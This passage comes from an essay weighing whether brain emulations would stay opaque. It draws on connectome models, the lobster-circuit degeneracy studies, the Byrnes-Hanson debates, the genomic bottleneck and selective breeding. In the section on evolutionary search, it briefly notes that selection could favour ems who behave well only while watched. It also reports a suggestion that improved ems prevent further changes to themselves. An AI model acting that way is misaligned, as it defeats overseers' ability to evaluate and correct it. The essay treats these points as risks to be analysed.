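Another approach builds the wiring into the controller that moves the body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks* reports that a simulated fly with such a controller started walking, walked straight and turned. These networks learn many of their settings, so the result shows that a controller with the fly's wiring can produce walking, but not that real flies walk in the same way.

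A newer map could close some of the gap, because it follows the wiring from the brain down into the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of checking by hand, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026). Within days of the map's publication in September 2026, a graduate student working with an AI model had a simulated fly moving around in the game Minecraft. Other people soon posted simulated flies playing other games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no complete loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

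For mammals, the most detailed data come from the MICrONS project, which in 2025 published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of tens of thousands of its neurons as the mouse watched videos. A companion model predicted how neurons in mouse visual cortex respond to new videos, and even to kinds of images it wasn't trained on. But the model was trained on recordings, not on the wiring, and it doesn't predict activity in the rest of the brain or the mouse's behaviour. It is also a large artificial neural network, so using it to explain the cortex would require explaining the model too.

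In the preface to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world are dedicated to the direct aims of brain emulation. Today's ignorance may come partly from lack of effort, which a rich em economy could remedy, and partly from the difficulty of the problem, but nobody can yet say how much comes from each.

### Many settings, one rhythm

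The rival models of fly vision are an example of degeneracy, in which circuits with different underlying settings produce the same behavior. The best-known study of degeneracy concerns a small group of neurons that moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Three kinds of neuron fire in turn, repeating the sequence about every second and a half.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They combined five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to overwhelming, and ran all 20,250,000 resulting circuits. About 20% produced the three bursts in the right order. They then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total), all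 15 features fell within the lobsters' range.

The circuits that produced the rhythm had little else in common. All 150 combinations of the model neurons could produce it, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh had to be weak. Two circuits could have nearly the same rhythm even when every setting compared differed at least threefold.

Degeneracy, in which many different settings produce the same behaviour, makes a circuit harder to explain. A researcher who measured every synapse in one lobster would have one working combination out of hundreds of thousands, and could not tell which of the measurements mattered. Nor could the researcher infer the settings from the lobster's behaviour.

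It also makes a circuit easier to change without breaking. If every synapse needed exactly the right strength, almost any edit to an em would damage it. In this circuit, about one random combination in 45 passed the strict test, and engineers working on an em would start from a combination that already worked. They might also learn which edits are safest. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started from 100 different models with a similar rhythm and found that these tolerated changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own properties.

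This tolerance helps only partly with redesign. If an engineer triples a synapse's strength and the circuit keeps its rhythm, the edit is safe but has given her nothing new. Prinz and colleagues searched for circuits that produce a rhythm lobsters already have. Most of the others fell silent, fired irregularly or fired in the wrong order, and nobody checked whether any of them did something more useful. Prinz and colleagues also suggest that animals adjust some settings to compensate for shifts in others. An em that copied this ability might gradually undo an engineer's change unless she switched that ability off.

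Real animals may not vary as much as the models do. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations could settle the matter. Grashow, Brookings and Marder later connected living neurons from the same part of the animal to a simulated neuron, and found that adjustments elsewhere in the circuit could compensate for differences between the living cells (*Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, 2010). Real circuits must also keep working when hormones and similar signals change, which Prinz and colleagues say could rule out some of their solutions. The lobster's stomach rhythm is also far simpler than any work an employer would want an em to do.

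### How separable are the parts?

An engineer who wants to change one function needs to know what else will change with it. Although a short path links almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, signals can fade along the way. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled how activity would spread through this wiring and found that it mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. Stimulating one group in the model had little effect on the rest. According to the paper, experiments have yet to show how well signals travel across a real fly brain. Another recent map, of the fly's whole nervous system, also shows many local circuits that join up to coordinate behaviour, as reported in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*.

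In Shiu's model, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391 at comparable strengths, with 250 neurons in common. Sugar and bitter tastes shared only two. The team confirmed the overlap between sugar and water in real flies by silencing their sugar-sensing neurons, which reduced their response to water. An engineer could probably alter the early handling of bitter tastes without affecting sugar, but she would struggle to change the response to water independently of sugar.

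Experiments that switch neurons on or off also give mixed evidence. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022) found that activating any single neuron in the fly's feeding pathway made the proboscis extend. Silencing the neurons nearest the motor neurons, one at a time, did not reduce the response, because the pathway has spare routes.

In people, damage to one brain region can disturb another that is intact. Neurologists call this diaschisis, a term Constantin von Monakow introduced in 1914. For instance, a stroke on one side of the upper brain often reduces activity in the opposite side of the cerebellum, at the back of the head. Patients often recover some of the lost function, though, partly because other regions take over. An engineer who removed a region from an em should therefore expect problems in other regions, some of them temporary.

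The effects of a stroke don't show what would happen if someone replaced a brain region instead of destroying it. A stroke deprives distant regions of the signals they normally receive, whereas a good replacement would keep sending them. Diaschisis, the disruption of regions far from an injury, is therefore evidence that brain regions depend on each other's output, but much weaker evidence that they depend on each other's internal workings. A brain is tangled in Hanson's sense only if its regions depend on each other's internal workings, or have so many connections that nobody could specify their output.

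### Predicting, explaining and changing

Prediction has improved the most. Researchers can now predict many of a fly's simple reactions from its wiring. In the worm, however, wiring does not predict every signal in the nervous system, and no model yet covers hunger, learning and memory along with everything else a nervous system does. Hanson's scenario requires prediction to succeed on a vastly larger scale, because otherwise there would be no ems to redesign.

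Scientists can explain some individual neural circuits. They have a clear account of how flies detect motion, and it matches experiments, so neural code is not completely opaque. But a reflex or a motion detector has an obvious function, which tells researchers what to look for. They know much less about what most of the human cortex does, and no study of a fly circuit has produced a theory of how a whole mind is organized.

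The evidence is weakest on changing circuits. Biologists can make a fly extend its proboscis by switching on a chosen neuron, and they can often use a model to choose it, but the fly already has that behaviour. The lobster and taste results suggest that some circuits would tolerate large edits and that some functions could be edited separately, so the evidence supports Hanson less on tangledness than on opacity. But none of these studies specified a new behaviour in advance and rewired a circuit to produce it. Researchers could make a modest first attempt in the fly models, for example by making bitter tastes encourage feeding while leaving grooming unchanged, and then check how many other behaviours had changed.

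## Would emulations still be opaque by the time they could be built?

Hanson's forecast depends on engineers being able to run an emulated brain before neuroscientists work out how the brain is organized. If the neuroscientists succeeded first, the human-like period would never begin.

### Porting a program without understanding it

Porting a program means moving it to a language or machine it was not written for. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that this requires knowing the program's language but not understanding the program. Suppose the old payroll program uses a language with forty kinds of instruction. A translator only has to learn exactly what each kind does, however long the program is. She can then rewrite it line by line in a modern language without knowing which lines calculate overtime.

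In a brain, the "language" consists of the kinds of small units and the signals they exchange. Hanson left open whether a unit would be a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells. Engineers would need a good enough model of each kind. Hanson thought such models must exist, because physics and chemistry act locally and brain states survive small disturbances. He allowed that they might be hard to find.

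*The Age of Em* gives a further reason to think people could learn this language. Processing signals is the brain's main job, so Hanson expects the parts of a cell that carry signals to be fairly isolated from the rest of its chemistry. Artificial ears and eyes already use this isolation. He concludes that within a millennium at most, people will understand in detail how brain cells handle signals.

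This is a reasonable argument that ems are possible, but it gives little reason to expect them before neuroscientists understand the brain's code. If good cell models take another three centuries, neuroscientists will also have three centuries to work out memory and motivation. Emulation is a shortcut only if modeling brain cells is much easier than understanding the code they run.

### Byrnes's case that understanding comes first

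Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what parts of the brain do, doubts that a brain can be emulated without reverse engineering it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he contrasts two kinds of em. The code for the first would be a huge list, in which neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. The code for the second would look like an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning rules and sensible names such as "value function", and a scan would fill in the numbers that a particular person's brain had learned. Byrnes takes Hanson to expect the first kind, but thinks only the second is likely to work. Both start with a map of a human brain's wiring, which he considers the slow and expensive part.

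One of his examples is breastfeeding. During suckling, certain neurons at the base of the brain fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which releases milk. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, and researchers took about twenty years to explain how they synchronize. In a model published in 2008, the neurons release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

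Someone who knows what these cells are for can skip all that and write a rule to release a pulse every few minutes during suckling. Building from the cells upwards requires discovering the backwards release first. Byrnes points out that these neurons were unusually easy to study and that the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce.

Another example is the timing of food aversions. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food afterwards, but it forms no aversion if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study found two chemical processes in the relevant neurons that start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, one lasting until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. Researchers who tested these neurons and assumed that only the last few seconds mattered would get baffling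 data. An em could do without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar processes help people pick up a line of thought they left three hours ago.

He then compares the two jobs. N is the number of different low-level components engineers must describe to port a brain, and M is the number of functional circuits scientists must explain to understand it. Hanson's argument requires N to be much smaller than M. Byrnes suspects that they are about equal, because the brain contains many oddities such as the synaptic triad, a junction where three neurons meet instead of two and one of them sends its output through its dendrites. He puts M at no more than a few thousand, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and these must build the whole body. But the same genes also have to specify the components, so this limit applies to N as well and doesn't show which number is larger.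 Engineers would also need to describe an unusual junction only once, however many circuits use it. Byrnes has shown that N is larger than it looks. This weakens Hanson's case but doesn't establish that porting would take as long as understanding.

### Finding the fault in a failed emulation

Byrnes's argument about repairs is stronger. Suppose engineers switch on an em of a lawyer, and she talks normally but loses track of any task after an hour. The scan may contain errors, a cell model may be wrong, or the engineers may have left out a class of signal. If they know which circuits keep recent thoughts available and how, they can check those circuits for anything missing. If they don't, they have, in his words, "a bad model and no clue how to fix it".

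Programmers who port payroll software get around this by running the old and new versions side by side on the same data and stopping at the first step where the numbers differ. They don't need to know what the step is for. Engineers working on ems could do the same if they had a recording of every cell in the living brain, but nobody can make one. According to Asimov Press, the most complete recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of its 302 neurons, and only when the worm is held still.

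*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a plan to emulate a human before 2040 and describes a substitute. The plan's proposer, who writes as davidad, suggests practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers can record a living organoid's activity, then slice it, scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. This would be a small side-by-side comparison that researchers could make without a theory of what the neurons were doing.

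An organoid isn't doing anything in particular, so researchers can't use it to tell a harmless error from a serious one. Almost any network of neurons with feedback produces rhythms, for instance, so a model with the right rhythm may still be wrong. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, worried in the same discussion that researchers would adjust settings endlessly until a bad model fitted the data very well. The lobster simulations, in which hundreds of thousands of different circuits produced an acceptable rhythm, suggest that fitting a bad model would be easy.

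Sandberg also proposed building an artificial network that performs a known computation, converting it into simulated brain tissue, and simulating a scan of that tissue. Researchers could then check whether their methods recover the computation. The test would expose mistakes in scanning and reconstruction, but it could not reveal a kind of signal that nobody had thought to include in the simulated tissue.

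Davidad argues that most such surprises can be ruled out in advance. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, which leaves chemicals time to drift only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else in fast thought must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. If so, engineers can ignore most of a cell's interior and concentrate on its membranes and synapses, including the many kinds of protein embedded there. He was about 70% confident that measuring those proteins would be a serious obstacle.

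Several readers objected that the argument covers only quick reactions. Learning takes place over hours and can involve slower chemistry inside the cell. Davidad agreed that ems made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Such an em might still do work she already knew how to do, but Hanson's economy relies on ems who train for years and then sell copies of themselves. Hanson's ems would therefore need the slow processes in Byrnes's examples.

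Byrnes also cites the failure to emulate the worm, though less confidently, because davidad had worked on that problem himself and remained hopeful. Asimov Press instead attributes the failure to a lack of the data needed to set each neuron's properties correctly. If that is the main problem, better recording would solve it without any theory of the worm's behaviour.

### Copying behaviour instead of cells

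A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted that cell-by-cell modelling would be far too expensive and suggested an alternative that, they wrote, strictly requires no neuroscience. Researchers would fill a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors and train an artificial neural network to make a simulated mouse behave like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan.

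If this worked for people, it would produce an opaque mind without the decades of work on cells. That mind might not be the same person, because the network could match someone on every recorded occasion and then behave differently in a new situation. Both davidad and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have raised this risk about training a network to imitate neural activity. The network also would not be an em in Hanson's sense, because it would not copy the brain's cells. Its makers could choose a different design from the start, so it offers little reason to expect human organization to last.

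Someone else in the comments imagined an AI that reverse-engineered a brain and then scrambled the em's code so that nobody else could read it. The opacity would then be deliberate. A firm that sold ems might well want to stop customers from reworking its product, but the firm could still redesign its ems, and so could any rival that made the same discovery.

Given these replies, Hanson could still be right that emulations would be opaque. To repair an em, engineers need to know how each part normally behaves, but not why it behaves that way or how the parts make a mind. They could record the oxytocin pulses and adjust the model until it pulsed correctly. But a detailed record of a region's inputs and outputs is most of what someone would need to replace that region with a different device. A successful port might therefore bring engineers closer to replacing parts of the brain than Hanson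 expects, even if they still didn't understand how the whole brain is organized.

### Smigrodzki and Hanson on object code

Rafal Smigrodzki put a similar objection to Hanson on the Extropy mailing list in June 2016. Hanson had asked him to imagine dozens of decades-old financial programs that did similar jobs and survived only as object code. Working out a generic financial program from them would be very hard, and Hanson thought working out a generic brain from scanned human brains would be hard for the same reason.

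Smigrodzki answered that old programs differ greatly in language and structure, whereas ems would differ only slightly from one another. That similarity would help, because researchers could compare a thousand scans to see which features everyone shares and which depend on the person, though they would still have to explain the shared features.

He also argued that whole scientific disciplines describe the brain on many levels, while a program has only a few remarks from its programmers. In Hanson's scenario, those disciplines would be far more advanced than they are now. Hanson did not address this point in his reply. He could say that only the study of cells needs to have advanced, but the scanners and recordings that reveal how cells work would also help people who study circuits, and working ems would help them even more. Asimov Press regards emulations mainly as scientific instruments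 for experiments that are impractical in living brains.

Smigrodzki's next example was the brain-machine interface, which reads brain signals through a few hundred electrodes and uses software to turn them into movement. It can move a limb while bypassing the spinal cord, the cerebellum and other structures. He took this as proof that people can divide the brain into useful parts even with crude equipment. Hanson replied that one case does not show that the brain is any more modular than most software.

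Hanson is right that the example is limited. The interface bypasses structures near the brain's output, which have the easily stated job of moving the arm where the person wants it. Nobody can give such a simple description of what the regions that plan a career do. But in 1994 Hanson wrote that evolution had mostly left old, complex brain systems alone and wrapped them in "new add-on modules", which is closer to Smigrodzki's view than to Hanson's later one.

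Their main disagreement was about learning. Smigrodzki said that programmers wrote out the old financial software in detail, whereas brains organize themselves from basic principles, using generic hardware and whatever information comes in. The principles take up far less space than the memories they produce, so engineers would need to know only a few of them to build a generic em.

Hanson replied that plenty of software learns too, and that if the old programs had done statistical analysis, they would be just as hard to decipher. He added that object code can be much larger than its source code for reasons unrelated to learning. He also said that nobody knows whether the brain's few principles work without "masses of other implementation details", or whether all parts of the brain use the same "language".

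His last remark could also count against porting. If he meant that different regions use different cellular signals, engineers would have more kinds of signal to understand before they could build an em. The remark supports his argument only if regions differ at a higher level, in how they represent information, while their cells are much alike.

### How long is the recipe?

Smigrodzki's claim about principles is partly about quantity, and biologists can check that part. Whatever a brain inherits must fit in the genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the genome's information capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections.

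The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds, so it can hold two bits, and the whole genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would therefore take

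10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

Other assumptions change the size of the gap but do not close it. Even when *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per synapse, which it considers implausibly low, the list is still some 17,000 times too long to fit in the genome. The worm's genome, by contrast, can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, and a complete table of connections among its 302 neurons needs fewer than 10⁵, so its genes could in principle specify every connection.

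Human genes must instead supply rules for wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which could lay out a grid of any size. Some evidence suggests the brain uses the same rules in many places. Zador notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, and that researchers have long suspected the cortex of repeating one basic circuit many times. This supports Smigrodzki and counts somewhat against Hanson's suggestion that different regions might use different languages.

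But a recipe can be much shorter than the brain's wiring and still be long. At 40 characters a line, 750 megabytes is enough for almost 19 million lines of program text. The recipe for the brain must be smaller, since the genome also builds the rest of the body and much of it may do nothing. Even 1% of the total would be nearly 190,000 lines, with ample room for the implementation details Hanson had in mind. The genome is too small to hold a separate instruction for every connection, but its size does not show that the principles are few.

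### Why a short recipe can be hard to read

A recipe can also be short and unreadable. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognize handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. They then trained a much smaller network to act as its genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them.

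The small network had only about 2,000 settings, yet the large network it generated classified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training. With an even smaller "genome", 1,038 times smaller than the large network, accuracy was still 79%.

This recipe is 322 times shorter than the wiring, but it is itself a neural network, and its 2,000 numbers come with no explanation of how to recognize a 7. They would still be easier to analyse than 600,000 numbers. Compression also seemed to change which features the large network detected. Its connections resembled general edge detectors, while those of an ordinary trained network looked more like templates for particular digits. Short recipes may therefore tend to produce general mechanisms, which are easier to explain. However, the digit recipe did not help in learning to recognize clothes, so it had not captured a general principle of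 vision.

In other cases, people can understand the recipe but not the network it produces. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the rules. The instruction is easy to understand, but it specifies a network with an enormous number of settings and doesn't explain why that network picks one move over another. If the brain's principles were of this kind, neuroscientists could know them all and still be unable to say how a particular em reaches a decision.

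Real genes probably encode something between a simple wiring rule and an instruction to find whatever works. Shuvaev and colleagues note that simple rules of development can explain repeated circuits in the retina, but do not usually produce networks capable of complex computation. A spider's ability to build a web must come from more specific genetic instructions, which nobody has yet worked out.

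### What the recipe leaves out

Even a complete understanding of the genome would not reveal what a person has learned, such as contract law. Zador gives the example of place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. They form a map the first time a young pup explores outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems to be innate, but the rat has to learn a new map for each new place. People likewise seem to be born with circuits for recognizing faces, but have to learn whose face is whose.

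Brains also differ by chance, because noise during development affects the wiring in ways that no one could predict from the genome, according to *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025). For similar reasons, *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional organization cannot be the same in everyone. A replacement part designed for one em might therefore need refitting for another. That would matter less in Hanson's economy than among humans. Most ems would be copies of a small number of people, so an engineer who had worked out one brain could use the results in millions of copies.

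Byrnes's readable em would have the same division. Its learning rules would have sensible names, but its memories and beliefs would remain what he calls "giant illegible databases of numbers". Editing what an adult em knows could stay difficult long after scientists understood how ems learn. This fits Hanson's doubts about implanting false memories.

The opacity of adult minds does much less to keep ems human, because someone who understood the recipe for a brain could leave adult minds alone and grow new ones. Byrnes imagines people training an em whose cortex has ten times as many neurons and whose only innate drive is to raise a company's share price. The em would form its own memories, so its makers would never have to decipher anyone else's. At a thousand times human speed, a twenty-year upbringing would take about a week. Hanson thought early upload technology would probably be unable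 to create a baby's brain from scratch or correctly model a child's brain development. Even if the contents of every adult mind stay opaque, his forecast depends on those limits lasting throughout the em era.

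## Can search reshape a mind that nobody understands?

Even if ems stayed opaque for a long time, people might still be able to change them by trial and error. Hanson expects this to yield mainly small improvements, but the human brain arose in roughly the same way. Evolution turned the brains of small early mammals into ours without a theory of memory or motivation.

Some of Hanson's critics therefore expect people to improve ems with evolutionary algorithms, which make random variants, score them and breed from the best. They think this could raise an em's intelligence efficiently, perhaps until the improved ems were clever enough to redesign themselves on purpose. They also expect it to change what the ems care about, because anyone who selects brains for cleverness without understanding them also selects whatever other traits come with it. One critic who discussed the idea with Hanson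 reported that Hanson did not seem very confident it would fail, but that he doubted the smarter ems would change em society dramatically.

### Copy, vary, test and keep the best

The procedure is short:

1. Copy an em many times.
2. Change some settings at random in each copy.
3. Give every copy the same work and score the results.
4. Keep the copy with the best score.
5. Copy the winner and start again.

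The operator needs write access to the settings and a way of scoring work, but no theory of how the em thinks.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this might achieve. Suppose random tweaks change an em's productivity by amounts that follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2%, so about two thirds of the variants are within 2% of the original. If a firm tests 10,000 variants, the best will be, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the middle, which makes it 3.85 × 2% = 7.7% more productive than the original. Ten rounds would multiply productivity by 1.077¹⁰, or about 2.1, if each works as well as the first. At a thousand times human speed, with tests lasting one subjective week, all ten rounds would take less than two hours.

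The firm sees only scores, though, and some high scorers are lucky or just good at tests. If scores correlate at 0.5 with true productivity, the expected gain per round halves to 3.85%, and ten rounds multiply productivity by about 1.46.

The expected gain in one round is

gain = m + r × k × s,

where m is the average effect of a tweak, s is the standard deviation of the effects, r is the correlation between score and true productivity, and k depends on the number of variants. The table uses s = 2% throughout.

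| Variants per round | Average effect (m) | Correlation (r) | Gain per round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 5.0% | 1.6 times |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 7.7% | 2.1 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 | 9.7% | 2.5 times |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.85% | 1.46 times |
| 10,000 | −2% | 0.5 | 1.85% | 1.2 times |
| 10,000 | −4% | 0.5 | −0.15% | no gain |

Testing a hundred times as many variants raises the ten-round result only from 2.1 to 2.5. The average effect of a tweak matters much more, and Hanson's claim about tangledness bears on that average. If the average tweak lowers an em's productivity by 4% and the scores are mediocre, the winning variant will typically be no better than the em the firm started with.

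Nobody knows how harmful the average tweak would be. Some people function well after surgeons remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere. But brains evolved to cope with injury and old age, not with a change to one kind of receptor everywhere at once.

The firm could also make smaller changes. If productivity varies smoothly with the settings and the em is already close to a good design, the average harm shrinks with the square of the size of the change, while the spread shrinks only in proportion to the size. Halving the changes in the last row of the table would reduce the average harm from 4% to 1% and the standard deviation from 2% to 1%. The expected gain would then be −1% + 0.5 × 3.85 × 1%, or about 0.9% per round, so the search would work again with these smaller changes.

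### Why ten rounds might not double an em's output

The doubling depends on the tenth round offering as much useful variation as the first. It probably wouldn't, because the firm would find the easy improvements early. If the spread of effects shrank by a fifth each round, ten rounds would yield a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.1, and further rounds would never raise it to 1.5. The firm could try new kinds of tweak, but it would have to think of them or extend the search to settings that are more dangerous to alter.

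Changes also interact. Turning up either of two chemical signals might help an em concentrate, while turning up both makes her frantic. The loop handles this fairly well because it tests each new change on top of the old ones, but it is bad at finding improvements that need several changes at once. Suppose a better form of memory requires five particular changes, each with 100 possible settings, and that any of the five is useless without the rest. Trying all 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations would take a million rounds of 10,000 variants. If each change had helped on its own, the firm could have found all five in 500 tests. Reorganizing a mind probably means making many changes that help only when combined.

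Slow tests are another difficulty. A week is long enough to see whether an em answers customers faster, but not whether she will still be sane and adaptable after thirty years. Running 10,000 variants for thirty subjective years each would use 300,000 em-years per round. A sensible firm would instead test all 10,000 for a week, the best 100 for a year and the best ten for thirty years. That comes to about 600 em-years, and at a thousand times human speed a round would take around eleven calendar days. Ten rounds would fit into four months, well within Hanson's em era of a year or two. But this works only if results from the first week help predict results in the thirtieth year, because the first test would discard a variant that starts slowly and becomes brilliant at fifty.

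The firm can reduce the effect of luck by testing the leading variants again, but this doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing. A firm that scores ems by the number of complaints they close per hour may end up with an em who hangs up on difficult customers. Each round then copies her habit into the next 10,000 variants. Ems also know what a test is, so the search could favour those who behave well only while someone is watching. The stronger the selection, the more likely the top scorer is to have won because of a flaw in the test.

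In this way, a search for ability could unintentionally change values. People who worry about this suggest leaving long gaps between rounds, so that the improved ems have time to work out how to prevent further changes, and stopping once the ems are a little cleverer than humans. Both precautions would require everyone with the technology to cooperate, since a rival who skipped them would get ahead. The experimenters might also not be cautious. If most tweaks do harm, the search produces many damaged copies, and an em who volunteers to run it on herself must be able to tolerate that.

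Selection can shift values even if nobody edits a brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition could favour groups of related ems whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups would coordinate unusually well, which might help solve global problems but might also make them more likely to override human values.

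### What selection did to foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, to see whether selecting for that alone would also produce other traits common in domestic animals, such as floppy ears and white patches. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team put a hand into each fox's cage and chose the animals that reacted with the least fear. About 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation became parents, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*.

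By the sixth generation, some of the foxes behaved like dogs. They whimpered for attention, wagged their tails and licked the experimenters. These "elite" foxes made up 2% of the selected population at that point, and their share later rose to about 70%, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

Nobody knew which circuits made a fox friendly. Belyaev's colleague Trut (1999) explains in *Early Canid Domestication* that he thought selecting for tameness meant selecting for changes in the systems that govern hormones and brain chemicals, and that these changes might affect the animal's whole development. The experiment did not depend on his being right, since the team only had to watch how each fox reacted to a hand.

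A search on ems could be much more intense than the fox breeding. If tameness followed a bell curve, the average fox parent would have been about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for the best of 10,000 ems. A fox also passes on only half its genes and breeds once a year, whereas an em's copies would inherit every change within minutes.

But the experiment changed the foxes less than its reputation suggests. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) compared the selected foxes with unselected ones. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the others, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. The selected foxes matured about a month earlier, and 16% had a longer breeding season, but no pups survived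 from matings outside the normal season. Brain size did not fall, and skull shape alone could not distinguish the two groups.

Other domestic animals show a similar pattern. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, concludes that domestication usually changes the threshold for triggering a behaviour but leaves the behaviour in place. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans, the birds became calmer and explored less but were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. Domestic pigs still want to build nests. In the terms used for ems, breeders have tweaked these animals many times without ever reorganizing them.

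Lord and colleagues also dispute how quickly the foxes changed. The Soviet fur farms had bought their animals from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows a fur farmer there holding an apparently tame fox, and the island's foxes already had white patches and sometimes floppy ears. On this account, Belyaev's ten generations of breeding made existing friendliness more common rather than creating it. Lord and colleagues point out that his later experiment on rats, which began with animals that already lived near people, also worked within 13 generations. When he tried river otters that were not used to people, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

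Trut disputes this. She told Science News, in *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, that more than 90% of the fur-farm foxes had been very fearful or very aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but considers Lord's tests for a domestication trait too restrictive. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also found the critique inadequate. *The domestication of the larynx* still treats the foxes as strong evidence that selection for tameness changes other traits too. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a rival explanation for the traits that domestic animals share.

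This dispute among biologists matters for ems, but each side's view partly supports Hanson and partly counts against him. If Belyaev was right, selecting for one kind of behaviour also altered coats, tails and breeding seasons, as one would expect if an animal's traits are tangled together. But the side effects were harmless, and the search still succeeded. If Lord and colleagues are right, the foxes became friendly without much else changing, which suggests that fear can be altered fairly independently of a fox's other traits. But in that case the experiment mostly rearranged existing variation, which Hanson always expected people to do.

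A search over ems would have less ready-made variation to draw on than fox breeders do. When two foxes mate, their pups receive new combinations of genes that have already worked in living foxes. Nobody could cross two adult ems in the same way, because each has learned different things and stored them in different wiring. A firm could choose the best person to copy, but after that it would depend on artificial changes that have never been tested in a brain.

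### What search did to enzymes

Chemists have used the same loop on molecules, with larger effects. An enzyme is a protein, a chain of a few hundred amino acids, that speeds up a chemical reaction. In the early 1990s, nobody could reliably predict which amino acids to replace to make an enzyme do something new. The chemist Frances Arnold made random changes to the gene for an enzyme, had bacteria produce the variants, tested them, and made further random changes to the best one. This method, called directed evolution, later won her a share of a Nobel Prize.

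One of Arnold's first targets was subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins and works badly in the solvent dimethylformamide. After several rounds, she and a colleague had a version that was 256 times as efficient as the original in 60% dimethylformamide. Only 10 of its 275 amino acids had changed, all in the flexible loops that connect the enzyme's main structural parts, so the search had greatly improved the enzyme without altering its basic architecture.

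Directed evolution can also produce abilities that no known organism has. In 2016, Arnold's group reported an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon. They started from a bacterial protein that normally carries electrons but also happened to catalyse this reaction weakly. Replacing three of its amino acids made it over 15 times as productive as the best catalysts chemists had designed.

Search can find a new function if the starting point already performs it a little. Ems might have many such partial abilities. For example, most people can follow one conversation while half listening to another, and a firm could select for em variants who catch slightly more of the second. It is less clear what existing ability search could build on to produce a mind that never forgets a word.

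Enzymes are also much easier to test than ems. A chemist can often measure the reaction she wants directly, within minutes, and it doesn't matter if the enzyme has lost some other ability. An employer cares about many of an em's abilities and has no quick way to measure most of them.

### Tuning with gradients

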